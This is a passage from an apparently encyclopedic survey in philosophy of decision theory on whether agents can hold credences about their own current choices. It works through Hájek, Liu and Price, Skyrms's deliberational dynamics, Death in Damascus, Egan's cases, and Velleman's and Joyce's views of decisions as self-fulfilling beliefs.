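Briggs's version of Reflection applies only to an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. It doesn't apply to a diner who accepts the strong thesis, because she expects to drop her credence about her order at seven instead. The betting argument for Reflection doesn't apply to her either, since it assumes that the later credence exists. Her present credence of 0.5 that she will order red is also consistent with what she expects after dinner, when her credence in having ordered red will be 1 or 0. Reflection therefore adds little to the objection from conditionalization. If it is irrational to drop the credence at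 seven, she is expecting to be irrational, and if it isn't, Reflection needs another exception.

### Known chances and other experts

The Principal Principle links credence to objective chance. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, imagines a coin that has an off-centre weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. If you are still sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, your credence in heads should be 0.5. Loewer states the usual proviso that you have no "inadmissible" information, meaning information about the outcome beyond information about its chance, such as a reliable report of how the coin landed.

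If the diner learns, while she is still choosing, that the chance of her ordering red is 70%, then by the Principal Principle her credence that she'll order red should be 0.7. But by the strong thesis she shouldn't have any credence about what she'll order. Hájek sides with the Principal Principle. This conflict is more direct than the others because it doesn't depend on what she believed at noon or how she came to stop believing it.

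If 70% is the chance at this moment, it already reflects the diner's present inclinations. If further reasoning pushes her towards white, the chance will change too. A defender might still call her reasoning inadmissible information, but that would at most entitle her to a credence other than 0.7, and wouldn't explain why she should have none. A defender could more plausibly reply that nobody ever learns such a chance, although Hájek needs only the coherent possibility that someone does.

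His more ordinary example is less successful. A diner who likes two wines equally may flip a fair coin to choose between them, and she should be 50% confident that she will order each one. Vavova replies in *Deliberation and prediction* that cases like this don't involve deliberation. That seems right, since a diner who has committed to following the coin flip has nothing left to decide.

Chance is an example of what Haim Gaifman calls an expert, a source whose probability you adopt as your own when you learn it. A meteorologist might be an expert about rain. If the diner regards her companion as an expert on what she orders, and hears him say 70%, she should be 70% confident too. A defender of the strong thesis has to say that she shouldn't defer to him while the choice is hers. Hájek's rule can't settle that, because it applies only to people she already treats as experts.

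### Comparisons, and finding out who you are

Hájek also thinks that people plainly compare the probabilities of their options. While deliberating, the diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are likelier than drinking a shot of petrol. The comparison with port is weak evidence that she assigns probabilities to her options. Anyone who has red and then port has red, so "red" is at least as probable as "red, then port" on every possible assignment of probabilities, and she can see this without assigning any herself.

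His example of a job offer is harder to explain away. Someone has spent weeks choosing between two universities when the dean of one raises its offer by $10,000. She would naturally think she has become more likely to go there, though she hasn't decided. A defender could say the job has only become more attractive to her. But she could also tell her family that a move is now more likely, and she would seem to mean it.

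Suppose you have a detailed file on an unnamed person's tastes, habits and present options, and you use it to work out how likely that person is to choose each option. You then discover that the file is about you. Hájek says it would be odd for your credences to vanish suddenly.

The claim that deliberation crowds out prediction runs into more trouble when you don't know who you are. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 in being each of two diners, and you think the first is 90% likely to order red and the second 40% likely. If learning which one you are wouldn't change those estimates, your credence that *you* will order red must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. To avoid having an option-credence, you have to give up at least one estimate, and because nothing distinguishes the two, you have to give up both. You then have no opinion about what a complete stranger will order. Hájek points out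 that the same happens if you are 99.9% sure which diner you are. You could keep your estimate for the other diner, but there is a small chance that you are that diner, in which case the claim forbids the estimate.

### How far the gaps reach

If deliberation crowds out prediction, the diner has no credence that she will choose red, and so none that she will have a headache tomorrow. Hájek's other examples extend the problem to beliefs about other people. A man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He can't have a credence that she will worry, since it would equal his credence that he will go to Iraq. If he has a twin who faces the same decision, and believes that they will choose alike, he can't have a credence about the twin's choice either.

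If people can't have credences about the choice they are now making, they can't have credences about some of their future choices either. Suppose someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, when pizza is two for one, and is sure he will make the same choice next Tuesday. A credence about next Tuesday's dinner would give him one about tonight's, so he can't have either. Levi wanted to let agents predict their later choices as they would a stranger's, but his view rules this out whenever someone takes today's choice as a guide to later ones, as people with habits often do.

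In a final example, the man is 90% confident that he will go somewhere on holiday. Going to Italy entails going somewhere, so his credence that he will go to Italy can't be above 0.9. Hájek thinks the strong thesis doesn't allow even this limit, so the man would have to be certain that he will go somewhere.

Hájek admits that a defender can accept all of this without contradiction. But the man may know his twin well, and nothing he knows about him has changed since yesterday, so it is implausible that he loses his opinion about his twin when he starts to think about his own holiday.

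### Miss Marple in the garden

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness* (DARC is Hájek's acronym for the strong thesis), reply that gaps like these are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that she is 75% confident would mislead us, because that was her view before lunch, but he has no other figure to give. Liu and Price compare her to a satnav that is recalculating a route. Any reasoner who needs time to update will have such gaps, and if a formal model can't represent them, Liu and Price consider that a fault in the model.

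The example closely matches Hájek's objections. Marple loses her credence after lunch and forms a new one at tea, and conditionalization, taken literally, produces neither change. If she knew in the morning that evidence would turn up at lunch and keep her busy all afternoon, Reflection, read literally, would have her suspend her opinion before she had seen anything. Because she believes the butler will probably strike again if he did it, she also has to suspend her credence that he will strike again. The constable can keep his credence about the butler only because he hasn't noticed the new evidence. This helps answer Hájek's complaint that a chooser knows more about her own inclinations than any onlooker, and so should be the last person to lack a credence.

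But Marple stops being 75% confident because she has learned something that she hasn't yet taken into account. At seven, the diner learns only that it is time to choose, which she expected. If the menu contained a surprise, such as a cheap Burgundy, she would have new evidence to consider. So would her companion if he read the menu, and his estimate of what she will order would be just as unsettled as hers. This kind of gap therefore doesn't come from being the one who chooses, and she doesn't have it if she knows the menu by heart.

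Liu and Price acknowledge this difference, which also affects their answer to the case of the file. They imagine Marple realising that the butler is a man she saw trying on a bowler in a hat shop last summer. Her credence that the man in the shop is the murderer had been close to zero, but now she suspends it too. But Marple has learned something new about that man, whereas the person with the file had already used everything in it. To explain both cases, Liu and Price turn to transparency, the idea that a chooser answers "what will I do?" by deciding what to do. Slow updating shows that gaps in a person's credences needn't be a problem, but it doesn't explain why choosing should create such gaps.

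Marple may not have a gap, either. Suppose the butler offers her tea in the garden. Her suspicion from before lunch is surely relevant to deciding whether to drink it. Liu and Price grant that one could describe her as keeping the 75% figure but flagging it as out of date. They think whether to call the flagged figure a credence is largely a matter of terminology.

### Wide credences and divided minds

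An imprecise credence might seem a compromise. Some philosophers represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities when her evidence is unspecific. Elga quotes Joyce and Levi as supporters of this approach in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. The diner's credence that she will choose red could then include every value between 0 and 1, so she would have a credence without being committed to any particular value.

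Levi rejects the compromise, saying that the set of permissible probabilities for an agent's options should be empty rather than include every probability. Hájek has little reason to accept the compromise either. If the diner's credence changes at seven from 0.5 to the whole range, it has still changed without evidence, and if she knows that the chance of red is 70%, the whole range is still wrong. Imprecision helps only with the spreading of gaps, since the diner can give a range for tomorrow's headache instead of having no credence about it.

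Vavova agrees with Hájek that gaps cause problems, and proposes that deliberation changes the role of an option-credence without removing it. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, a woman who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon, so the chance that she will stick to the training is 30%. In a variant, she always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should treat the two cases alike. Vavova thinks the runner shouldn't, because the training is up to her and the lottery isn't. The runner still has to take the 30% into account, though. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit, for example, may pick a method that is bound to fail.

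Vavova only sketches what the different role might be. The runner could be more confident of success than the chance warrants, which would violate the Principal Principle, or she could trust the 30% estimate less than she trusts the lottery odds. If neither works, Vavova would consider revising the formal theory. But months of training depend on many later choices, which Levi allows the runner to predict. Vavova's example is therefore better evidence about resolutions than about the choice a person is making now.

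The most promising compromise is Rabinowicz's divided mind, in which the part that chooses has no access to the credence. The diner's 0.5 then remains in the part that forms credences, and that part can obey conditionalization and the Principal Principle without interruption. This also fits Howard Sobel's remark to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we think we will do, we can switch to wondering about it and find that we already had an opinion. Sobel thought that only someone trying to save an argument would say the opinion had just formed.

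Whether deliberation crowds out prediction in human minds is partly an empirical matter. Liu and Price describe two imaginary creatures that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate how it will land while it is in the air. The other unplugs its whole processor and tosses that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, she may be more like the second creature. But Hájek points out that she can have a credence without attending to it, so a lack of attention doesn't show that she has lost the credence.

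If defenders of the strong thesis accepted the divided mind, they would have to give up the thesis as Rabinowicz states it, because the diner would have a credence about her options. Levi could accept this, because he allows such credences as long as they play no part in the choice. Price has moved in the same direction. According to Hájek, Price suggested in a 2015 talk that option-credences are "muted" during deliberation and don't guide the decision. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, but he wonders what a credence is if it doesn't do what credences normally do.

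Rabinowicz still doubts that the choosing part needs this protection, which would be a handicap in some problems. For instance, a causal decision theorist facing the two closed boxes couldn't apply her theory if the part of her that chooses had no access to her credence that she will take the left one.

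## Deliberation as repeated self-prediction

A causal decision theorist who faces the two closed boxes needs a credence that she will take the left one in order to calculate which is better. The result is also evidence about what she will do, so it gives her a reason to change that credence. If her credence is 0.3, the left box is better, so she should expect to take it. But once her credence rises above 0.375, the right box is better.

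On one view, an agent deliberates largely by estimating what she will do, working out what that implies about her options, and revising the estimate until it stops changing. Hájek uses this view against the strong thesis, because it makes option-credences part of deliberation. Brian Skyrms developed the view in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). An earlier idea of Jeffrey's explains why an agent might need to revise her estimate in this way.

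### Ratifiable options

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when one supposes that one has decided to take it. Jeffrey introduced this test to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem. He advised an agent to judge her options as she expects to judge them after deciding. She supposes a decision, which she might not carry out, so she can ask what would happen if she decided on one box and then took both.

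Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable about her decisions and she has decided to take one box. She is then 90% confident that the $1 million is there, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, and she would rather take both. If she has decided to take both boxes, she is only 10% confident that the million is there, so taking both is worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000. She still prefers taking both, so that is the only ratifiable decision.

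Some problems have no ratifiable option. The best known is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized in 1978. A traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects to find her, and he will go only there. Suppose she values survival at 10 and death at 0, going to Aleppo lowers either value by 1, and Death's forecast is 90% reliable whichever city she chooses.

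Let *p* be her credence that she will be in Damascus. Her credence that Death will be there is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. She survives if she and Death are in different cities, so a causal decision theorist values her options like this:

- Damascus: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) = 9 − 8*p*
- Aleppo: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) − 1 = 8*p*

If she is sure that she will stay, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo is worth 8, so she has a reason to flee. If she is sure that she will flee, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo is worth 0, so she has a reason to stay.

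An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this difficulty. She thinks she has a 10% chance of surviving in either city, so Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo is worth 0, and she stays.

### Skyrms's dynamics

In Skyrms's model, the traveller doesn't jump from one certainty to the other. She compares each option with the status quo, whose value is the average of the options' values, weighted by her credences in them. An option's gain is its advantage over the status quo, or zero if it has none. Her new credence in an option is

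*p*′ = (*kp* + gain) / (*k* + sum of gains)

where a larger *k* means that she changes her mind more slowly.

Suppose *k* is 10 and she starts with *p* = 0.5. Damascus is worth 5 and Aleppo is worth 4, so the status quo is worth 4.5. Damascus has a gain of 0.5 and Aleppo has none. Her new credence in staying is (10 × 0.5 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5), or about 0.524. Damascus is now worth about 4.81 and Aleppo about 4.19, so her next step is smaller and takes her to about 0.537. If she starts at 0.9 instead, Aleppo is worth much more than Damascus, and her credence in staying falls to about 0.606 and then to 0.581. From either side she approaches 0.5625, where 9 − 8*p* = 8*p*. At that credence both cities are worth 4.5, so neither has a gain and she is in equilibrium.

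She has to revise her credence slowly enough for this to work. With *k* = 1 she overshoots, and her credence ends up alternating between about 0.17 and 0.87. She avoids this alternation if she revises her credence continuously instead of in steps.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many options and states and a small change in the agent's credences only slightly changes the credences she revises them to. With two options, her new credence in one of them can be plotted against her old one on a square. The plot is an unbroken line from the left side to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two credences are equal.

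There may be more than one equilibrium, however. Suppose the predictor instead put $100 in the left box if he expected her to take the left box, or $150 in the right box if he expected her to take the right box. If her credence in taking the left box starts above 0.625, it climbs to 1 and she can expect $90. If it starts below 0.625, it falls to 0 and she can expect $135. Skyrms's rule can therefore lead her to the worse box just because she initially expected to take it. Arntzenius responds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats. Such an agent doesn't need to go through the steps, and he calls the model of changing credences a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist.

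### Egan's cases

In 2007, Andy Egan used unstable problems to argue that causal decision theory gives bad advice. Arntzenius assigns numbers to one of them. Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. Pushing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't.

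Pushing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. Egan finds pushing irrational, because deciding to push would give Johnny good reason to think he is about to kill himself. Once Johnny is sure he will push, pushing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

Johnny's initial credences already include a prediction about whether he will push. Since he is sure that he isn't a psychopath if he doesn't push, his 0.01 credence that he is a psychopath must equal 0.9 times his credence that he will push, which is therefore about 0.011. Pushing looks good to him only because he is almost certain that he won't do it. Joyce makes this point about another of Egan's examples and denies that causal decision theory requires agents to act on their first calculation. In his view, the theory evaluates an agent's options given her current beliefs, and she should act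 on that evaluation only if it reflects all her evidence about what her acts would cause and is compatible with her being confident that she will act rationally.

Johnny's figure of 8.9 fails both conditions. His preference for pushing is evidence that he will push, and so that he is a psychopath, but he hasn't taken it into account. If he were confident that he would do what he prefers, he would stop preferring it. He reaches equilibrium when pushing is worth 0, which requires a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath and 10/99, or about 10%, that he will push. (Arntzenius prints 1/11 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but pushing would then still be worth 1.)

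Some philosophers think causal decision theorists can answer Egan without any of this. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, Egan's cases don't either. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan judges the theory's advice using a different description of the situation from the one the advice was based on. But Cantwell accepts that the theory can recommend unratifiable acts, and thinks this raises a problem about forming intentions. Johnny, for example, can hardly form a stable intention to push if forming it makes him want to give it up.

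### What the traveller should do at equilibrium

Arntzenius and Joyce both want the traveller to end her deliberation at equilibrium, but they disagree about what she may do next. Arntzenius tentatively holds that ending deliberation with a credence of 0.5625 in staying just is making a "mixed decision". He doesn't mean that she lets a weighted coin decide, since people rarely have one, and having one would change the problem by giving her extra options. On his account, decision theory assesses her credences about what she will do and doesn't classify either act as rational or irrational, which he admits is odd.

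He adopts it because he thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. At 0.5625 the traveller has nothing to regret, because both cities are worth 4.5. But she still has to end up in one of them, and his account prevents regret only until she notices whether she is staying or leaving. If she finds herself on the road to Aleppo, she becomes 90% confident that Death is waiting there and wishes she had stayed.

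Joyce accepts that she will have regrets but doesn't count them against a decision when no option is ratifiable. He lets her pick either city at equilibrium because neither is better. Her credences then reflect how strongly she leans towards each. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal often relies on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

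Joyce's account has its own difficulty, which appears in Egan's Murder Lesion case. You can shoot at a tyrant, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, or refrain, which is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Your initial credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. As you become more confident that you will shoot, your credence that you have the lesion rises too, and you reach equilibrium when it is 0.5, where shooting is also worth 0.

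Joyce describes two ways to get there. Your initial credences imply that you are 75% likely to have the lesion given that you shoot, and 12.5% likely given that you don't. If you hold these figures fixed, you end up with a credence of 0.6 that you will shoot. If you instead hold fixed the 70% and 10% rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, you end up at 0.4, so you lean towards refraining. Joyce prefers the second method because you have no reason to think that you are an exception to the statistics, but he admits that he has no principled argument for it. His conclusion that a rational agent leans towards refraining depends on this choice of method.

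### When acts stop being evidence

These calculations for Death in Damascus assume that the traveller's act remains equally good evidence of Death's location throughout her deliberation. Ellery Eells suggested that it need not. If Death can forecast her act only from her beliefs and desires, and she comes to know these fully, her act gives her no further evidence about where he is. Simon Huttegger built this idea into a model of evidential deliberation, in which the probabilities of a state given each act move towards each other over time. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes if these probabilities become equal.

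Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, finds that the model doesn't reconcile the two theories so easily when no option is ratifiable. Let *s* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays in Damascus, and *f* the probability that he is there given that she flees to Aleppo. An evidential decision theorist values Damascus at 10*s* and Aleppo at 10(1 − *f*) − 1 = 9 − 10*f*, so Damascus is better if *s* + *f* is above 0.9 and Aleppo is better if it is below.

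With 90% reliability, *s* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.9, so they add up to 1. Suppose both move steadily towards their average of 0.5, which Khan considers a plausible way for the correlation to disappear. Their sum stays at 1, so Damascus remains better and she becomes certain that she will stay. But if Death were right about only 70% of the people who flee, *f* would be 0.7 and the sum would be 0.8, and she would become certain that she will flee. She would end up at the causal decision theorist's equilibrium only if she started at exactly the right values, or if the correlation disappeared along a different path at just the right speed. Khan thinks this reconciliation looks forced.

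In Huttegger's model, the traveller's credence in staying doesn't affect the value of either city. The credence rises while Damascus is better and falls while Aleppo is better, but *s* and *f* change independently of it. Spohn could accept this credence as a record of how the traveller's deliberation is going without giving it any role in her choice.

### Choosing against one's own beliefs

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise a different objection to the causal decision theorist's equilibrium. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Carl, a causal decision theorist, could go back and forth until Death arrives, give up after a few rounds, or deceive himself about where he is going. He could also follow Joyce and settle on a credence of 50.05% that he will stay. Both cities are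 then worth $499,500 to him, because he values each as if it gave him about an even chance of survival, even though he believes he will certainly die wherever he goes.

Suppose someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so if Carl uses it to choose the city, he has a 50% chance of survival. Allowing for the price of the coin and an even chance of paying for the trip, he values this option at $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499. He turns it down because he values it at a dollar less than going to either city. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also uses a counterexample of Ahmed's to argue that causal decision theory leaves out some of the ways the world depends on what an agent chooses.

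A causal decision theorist could reply that Carl's valuations are supposed to differ from his beliefs about what will happen. He calculates them with Death's location held fixed because he can't affect it, just as a two-boxer holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. This position is consistent but hard to accept, since Carl himself believes that buying the coin would raise his chance of survival from 0 to 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares would have him choose as if he were setting the output of the decision procedure that Death has modelled. He would then expect to meet Death in whichever city he chose, and would stay in Damascus to save $1,000.

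The coin example casts doubt on the theory that makes Carl's credence about where he will go matter, because someone who expects Death to follow her doesn't need such a credence to decide to stay. The example doesn't show that Carl is wrong to have one.

### Predictions or half-formed intentions

The numbers in these models may not be credences. Skyrms describes them as a state of indecision, which he distinguishes from the agent's credences about what she will do. One could read the traveller's 0.524 as a half-formed intention to stay. (Some philosophers think an intention is itself a belief about what one will do, which would weaken the contrast.) But her credence that Death will be in Damascus is 0.1 + 0.8*p* only if *p* is her credence that she will stay. An inclination to stay is evidence about Death only if she also treats it as evidence about what she will do.

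However, these numbers change in an odd way for predictions. If the traveller knows that she follows Skyrms's rule, then when her credence is 0.5 she can work out that it will soon be 0.524 and will eventually approach 0.5625. By the Reflection Principle, her credence should already match the one she expects to end up with, so she should move to 0.5625 at once. The intermediate steps make sense as predictions only if she can't foresee the results of her own calculations. Hájek appeals to both Reflection and Skyrms's model in arguing against the strong thesis, but an agent who satisfied Reflection and knew that she followed Skyrms's rule would skip the intermediate steps.

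Joyce also calls talk of deliberation a crutch and thinks that only the equilibrium matters. He interprets the numbers during deliberation as predictions, because he assumes that people tend to do what they are most motivated to do, but he doesn't regard the equilibrium numbers as straightforward predictions. The traveller ends up believing that people with her motives stay 56.25% of the time, but her credence that she herself will stay needn't be 56.25%.

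A defender of the strong thesis could use this distinction, since Levi never objected to credences about other people. But the traveller knows of nothing that sets her apart from other people with her motives. If she has any credence that she will stay, it is hard to see why it should differ from 0.5625.

### Whether the credences do any work

If causal decision theory is correct, Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role in choice is false here, as it was with the two closed boxes. On the kind of theory Levi accepts, the traveller can decide to stay without predicting anything about herself. Even if she is a causal decision theorist, she can't use *p* to choose between the cities, because both are equally good at equilibrium. She uses it only to avoid acting on a calculation that her own decision would invalidate.

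The claim that deliberation in general consists largely of revising such credences goes further. For the diner, white wine is worth 14 and red is worth 10. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in ordering white and *k* is 10, Skyrms's rule takes her to 0.583 and then on towards 1. But the wines are worth 14 and 10 whatever her credence is. Her deliberation consisted of working out those two values, and the change in her credence only reflects the result.

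## Decisions as self-fulfilling beliefs

In Skyrms's model, the diner grows more confident that she will order white as she works out that she prefers it, but this confidence looks like a by-product of her deliberation. David Velleman and Joyce think instead that a decision is itself a belief, and that this belief helps cause the act.

Velleman and Joyce both draw on Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in *Intention* (1957) that an agent's practical knowledge of her action is "the cause of what it understands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that Anscombe meant a formal cause, which is roughly what makes a piece of behaviour the kind of action it is. Velleman and Joyce instead mean that the belief is an efficient cause, which brings the act about.

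A state that produces what it represents can arguably still be a belief, even though beliefs are supposed to fit the world and not the other way round. In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, distinguishes what produces a match between a state and the world from what is at fault when they don't match. A self-fulfilling belief, which is true because someone holds it, helps produce the match, as the shopping list does. But if it turned out false, the fault would lie in the belief, as it does in the detective's record.

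### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, sets out how Velleman thinks the belief does its work. People have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This gives them an extra motive to do whatever they expect to do. Suppose that for the diner, this motive adds 5 to the value of the wine she expects to order:

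| | White | Red |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to order white | 14 + 5 = 19 | 10 |
| She expects to order red | 14 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

She orders white if she expects to order white, and red if she expects to order red. If she knows this, she can believe either without risk of being wrong. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom and uses it to explain why people feel free when they decide. He thinks they mistake being entitled to believe any of several things about what they will do for being able to do any of them. Holton quotes the underlying distinction in *Free Will XV*. The future is causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how one must describe the future to describe it correctly.

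The freedom has limits. If the extra motive is worth only 3, expecting red raises the motive for red to 13, still less than the 14 for white. The diner would order white whatever she expected, so a belief that she would order red would be false. Velleman accepts the odd consequence that people can't decide on acts they are already very strongly motivated to do.

Evidence about what she will do doesn't limit the freedom in the same way. Velleman adapts another of Anscombe's examples, in which a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, where the nurse will take him, and the nurse will take him wherever the doctor says. Suppose the doctor already has conclusive evidence that the patient will end up in the operating theatre. He would still have been right if he had said "the ward", because the nurse would have taken the patient there instead. Similarly, Velleman thinks that someone with conclusive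 evidence that she will order white may still believe that she will order red. As Fernandes notes, a person could then rationally believe a reliable forecast of her decision and go on deliberating. This would conflict with the weak thesis as well as the strong one, because the weak thesis rules out her being certain of what she will choose.

### Joyce's division of labour

For Joyce, the belief is about the decision and not about the act. The diner's belief that she decides on white *is* her deciding on white, much as uttering "I promise" is promising. A second belief connects the decision to the act. If she regards the order as under her control, she is certain that deciding on white will cause her to order it and that deciding against it will cause her not to. Writing A for the act and dA for the decision to do it,

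P(A|dA) = 1 and P(A|d-not-A) = 0

If she is also sure that she will decide one way or the other, her credence in A equals her credence in dA.

Joyce thinks these credences help cause the act but do not justify it. "I am likely to order white, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The agent is justified in ordering white because it is worth 14 to her and red is worth 10, and neither figure depends on her credence that she will order white. As she sees that white is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided.

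Joyce therefore agrees with Spohn about justification, but he objects that a theory of choice should also explain how deliberation leads to action. Joyce (2002) considers beliefs about one's own acts essential to any plausible account of human agency. He even describes credences in acts as a kind of epiphenomenon, the word Levi uses to dismiss them, but he thinks they accompany credences in decisions, which cause the acts.

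Part of his argument is that nobody can have the two conditional credences above without unconditional credences in dA and A. Liu and Price reply that many philosophers, including Ramsey, think a person can have a conditional credence without the unconditional ones. The argument then depends on the claim about causes.

Whether the claim about causes conflicts with the strong thesis depends on when the belief appears. If the diner forms it only at the moment of decision, she may have had no credence about her order until then, and Levi can agree. Joyce's own version does conflict with the thesis, because her confidence passes through intermediate values while she is still deliberating. (Liu and Price think even this disagreement is largely about what to call a belief.)

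Joyce also holds that an agent's evidence supports her credence at every stage, since any rise in her confidence is itself evidence for that rise. Readers can check this with a little algebra.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that an agent will do something when her credence that she will do it is *p*. Her forecast is accurate only if *p* is a fixed point of *f*, meaning that *f*(*p*) = *p*.

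Suppose someone is more likely to go for a run if she expects to, but sometimes surprises herself, so that when her credence that she will run is *p*, the chance that she will is *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Setting this equal to *p* gives 0.2*p* = 0.1, so the only fixed point is 0.5. If her credence is 0.9, the chance that she will run is 0.82. If she corrects her credence to 0.82, the chance falls to 0.756. Each correction leaves her credence 80% as far from 0.5 as it was before. Raising her credence from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance by only 0.32, so her confidence is only partly self-fulfilling, which is not enough for Joyce's claim.

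Now suppose the diner likes both wines equally, at 14, and that Velleman's extra motive is worth 5 multiplied by her credence that she will order the wine in question. Red is then worth 14 + 5*p* and white is worth 14 + 5(1 − *p*). She orders red if *p* is above 0.5 and white if it is below, and she tosses a coin if it is exactly 0.5:

- *f*(*p*) = 0 if *p* is below 0.5
- *f*(*p*) = 0.5 if *p* is 0.5
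- *f*(*p*) = 1 if *p* is above 0.5

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Velleman's freedom is the choice between 0 and 1. Joyce's intermediate credences fit this case less well, because at 0.7 she is certain to order red and her credence should be 1. He could answer that at 0.7 she hasn't finished deliberating and might yet think of something that favours white. But then her credence reflects ordinary uncertainty about where her reasoning will lead, and it isn't self-fulfilling.

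A contrarian may have no fixed point. Suppose she orders red if her credence in ordering it is 0.5 or less, and white otherwise. Then *f*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is at most 0.5 and 0 when *p* is higher, so every forecast she could make is wrong.

She has no fixed point only because her behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. If *f* is continuous, it must have a fixed point, for the reason Arntzenius gave for equilibria. An unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. For example, a milder contrarian with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* has a fixed point at 0.5.

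A continuous *f* can have several fixed points. In 2013 Hilary Greaves described a man who is about to leap across a chasm and whose chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Then *f*(*p*) = *p*, so every credence is a fixed point. Joyce's claim about rising confidence holds exactly only in this case. Accuracy, in the sense of matching the chance, gives the man no reason to prefer one credence to another.

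One might try to choose with a finer measure. A common one penalises a forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. At a fixed point the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and 0 at either extreme. By this measure, being sure of success and being sure of failure are equally good, and both are better than any credence in between, though the man presumably prefers being sure of success.

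It can also favour forecasts that aren't accurate. The runner's only accurate credence is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. If she were certain that she wouldn't run, there would still be a 10% chance that she would, but her expected penalty would be only 0.1. Her credence would be slightly wrong, but the penalty would be lower because her action would be easier to predict. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in general, when a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually isn't what the forecaster would believe after making it. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point, but with three or more outcomes none can guarantee this.

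Greaves has a stranger case. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, they will all come out. If she believes what she sees, her expected penalty for her beliefs about the other ten is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies it, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief and none for the rest, so her beliefs end up more accurate overall. Few people would call this rational. Knowing that beliefs will be accurate if you adopt them doesn't seem to be a good enough reason to adopt them, and this is the main complaint against Velleman and Joyce.

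### Believing before there is evidence

Paul Grice objected in 1971 that if intending were just believing, it would be a kind of wishful thinking. The diner's desire to order white would lead her to believe that she will. Joyce accepts that forming beliefs this way would be wishful thinking about most things. He thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are an exception because they are self-fulfilling, so having such a belief provides evidence that it is true.

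If a decision is a belief that makes itself true, the evidence for it arrives only once you hold the belief. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, raises this worry by comparing intention with the faith of a climber imagined by William James, who can escape only by a dangerous leap he has never attempted. He will make it if he is confident and fall if he doubts himself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a purer case, in which a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. If you believed it was red, you would be right, and the same goes for blue, but it is hard to see how you could form either belief, or what would entitle you to.

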